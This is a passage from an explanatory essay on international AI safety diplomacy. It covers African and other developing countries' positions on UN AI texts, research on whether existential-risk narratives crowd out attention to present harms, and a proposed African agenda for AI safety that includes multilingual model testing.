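Burkina Faso's co-sponsorship is more revealing about internal threats, because the country ranks second in the world for the impact of terrorism. The text it co-sponsored, on technology and sovereignty, left out military uses, and none of the published accounts mentions armed groups. The ruling junta may have wanted to please Russia, its ally. But Mali and Niger, which depend on Russian troops, are not among the co-sponsors that Kommersant names, so ties to Russia alone do not explain Burkina Faso's decision.

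Zambia is at peace and also wanted more access. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists it, along with Nigeria and Pakistan, among the 28 original sponsors of China's text in 2024. By 2026 the sponsor, the procedure and relations between the major powers had changed, but Zambia's need for computers and engineers was much the same. A government that wants poorer countries in a coalition on frontier AI safety would do well to settle the funding first and avoid making them choose between Moscow and Brussels.

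The full Assembly is due to consider the text in December 2026. The text would not be binding, and nothing in the published accounts of it concerns testing frontier models or reporting incidents.

### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Some researchers think the coalition is a bad idea because it would direct scarce attention to the wrong dangers. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this argument against an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They wanted governments to address worker exploitation, biased systems and concentrated power, and thought talk of an AI apocalypse distracted from these harms.

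In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or described its benefits. They then asked how worried participants were about various risks.

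Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and false information, which concerned them much more to begin with. This suggests that worry about extinction does not reduce worry about other harms.

This is good evidence about the public in two rich countries over a short time. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a survey participant can worry about several risks at once, but a ministry with only one AI expert cannot send that person to both a meeting on loss of control and one on computing power. Small missions in New York face that choice every week. The experiments also could not measure the effect of years of headlines.

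A better test of the effect on governments would track staff and money. If frontier AI safety crowds out other work, a ministry that takes it up should cut its work on fraud, discrimination or jobs, and a ministry that ignores it should not. The summits offer only mixed evidence. Bletchley focused on frontier AI, but the later summits in Paris and New Delhi gave more time to access, so the early attention to extreme risks did not keep other subjects off the agenda for long. But the International AI Safety Report dropped its separate chapter on the global AI divide when it shifted its focus to frontier risks in 2026.

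### An African agenda for AI safety

Other researchers want to widen AI safety rather than abandon it. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues argue that Africa faces its own set of risks, including election deepfakes, dependence on foreigners for data, scarce computing power, job losses and a heavy share of the environmental damage. This list has more in common with the African Union's communiqués than with a company's safety framework. The item closest to regime security is election deepfakes.

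Segun, Adams and colleagues propose five measures:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests of AI models in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union

The language tests are the most useful of these for a wider coalition. A test that finds a model giving dangerous answers in Hausa helps Nigeria counter recruiters and helps the developer close a gap that attackers elsewhere could exploit by translating their prompts. African institutions and the companies need each other for this work, because the institutions have the speakers to design such tests and the companies have the models.

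An institute would be harder to set up. When Segun, Adams and colleagues wrote, no African country had a dedicated one, although several had teams that respond to computer security incidents. Those teams could also take reports of AI incidents at little extra cost. But an institute would need the developer's permission to test a frontier model before release, and no African government has the market power that the EU uses to demand it. A single institute acting for the AU's 55 members would have more bargaining power than Kenya has alone.

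African AI safety researchers do not all prioritize the same risks. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote the agenda, founded the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which supports African researchers working on catastrophic risks from AI. Their governments may have more immediate worries, but a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus would reach Nairobi too, and Kenya would have fewer hospital beds and vaccine factories than Britain or the United States to respond to it.
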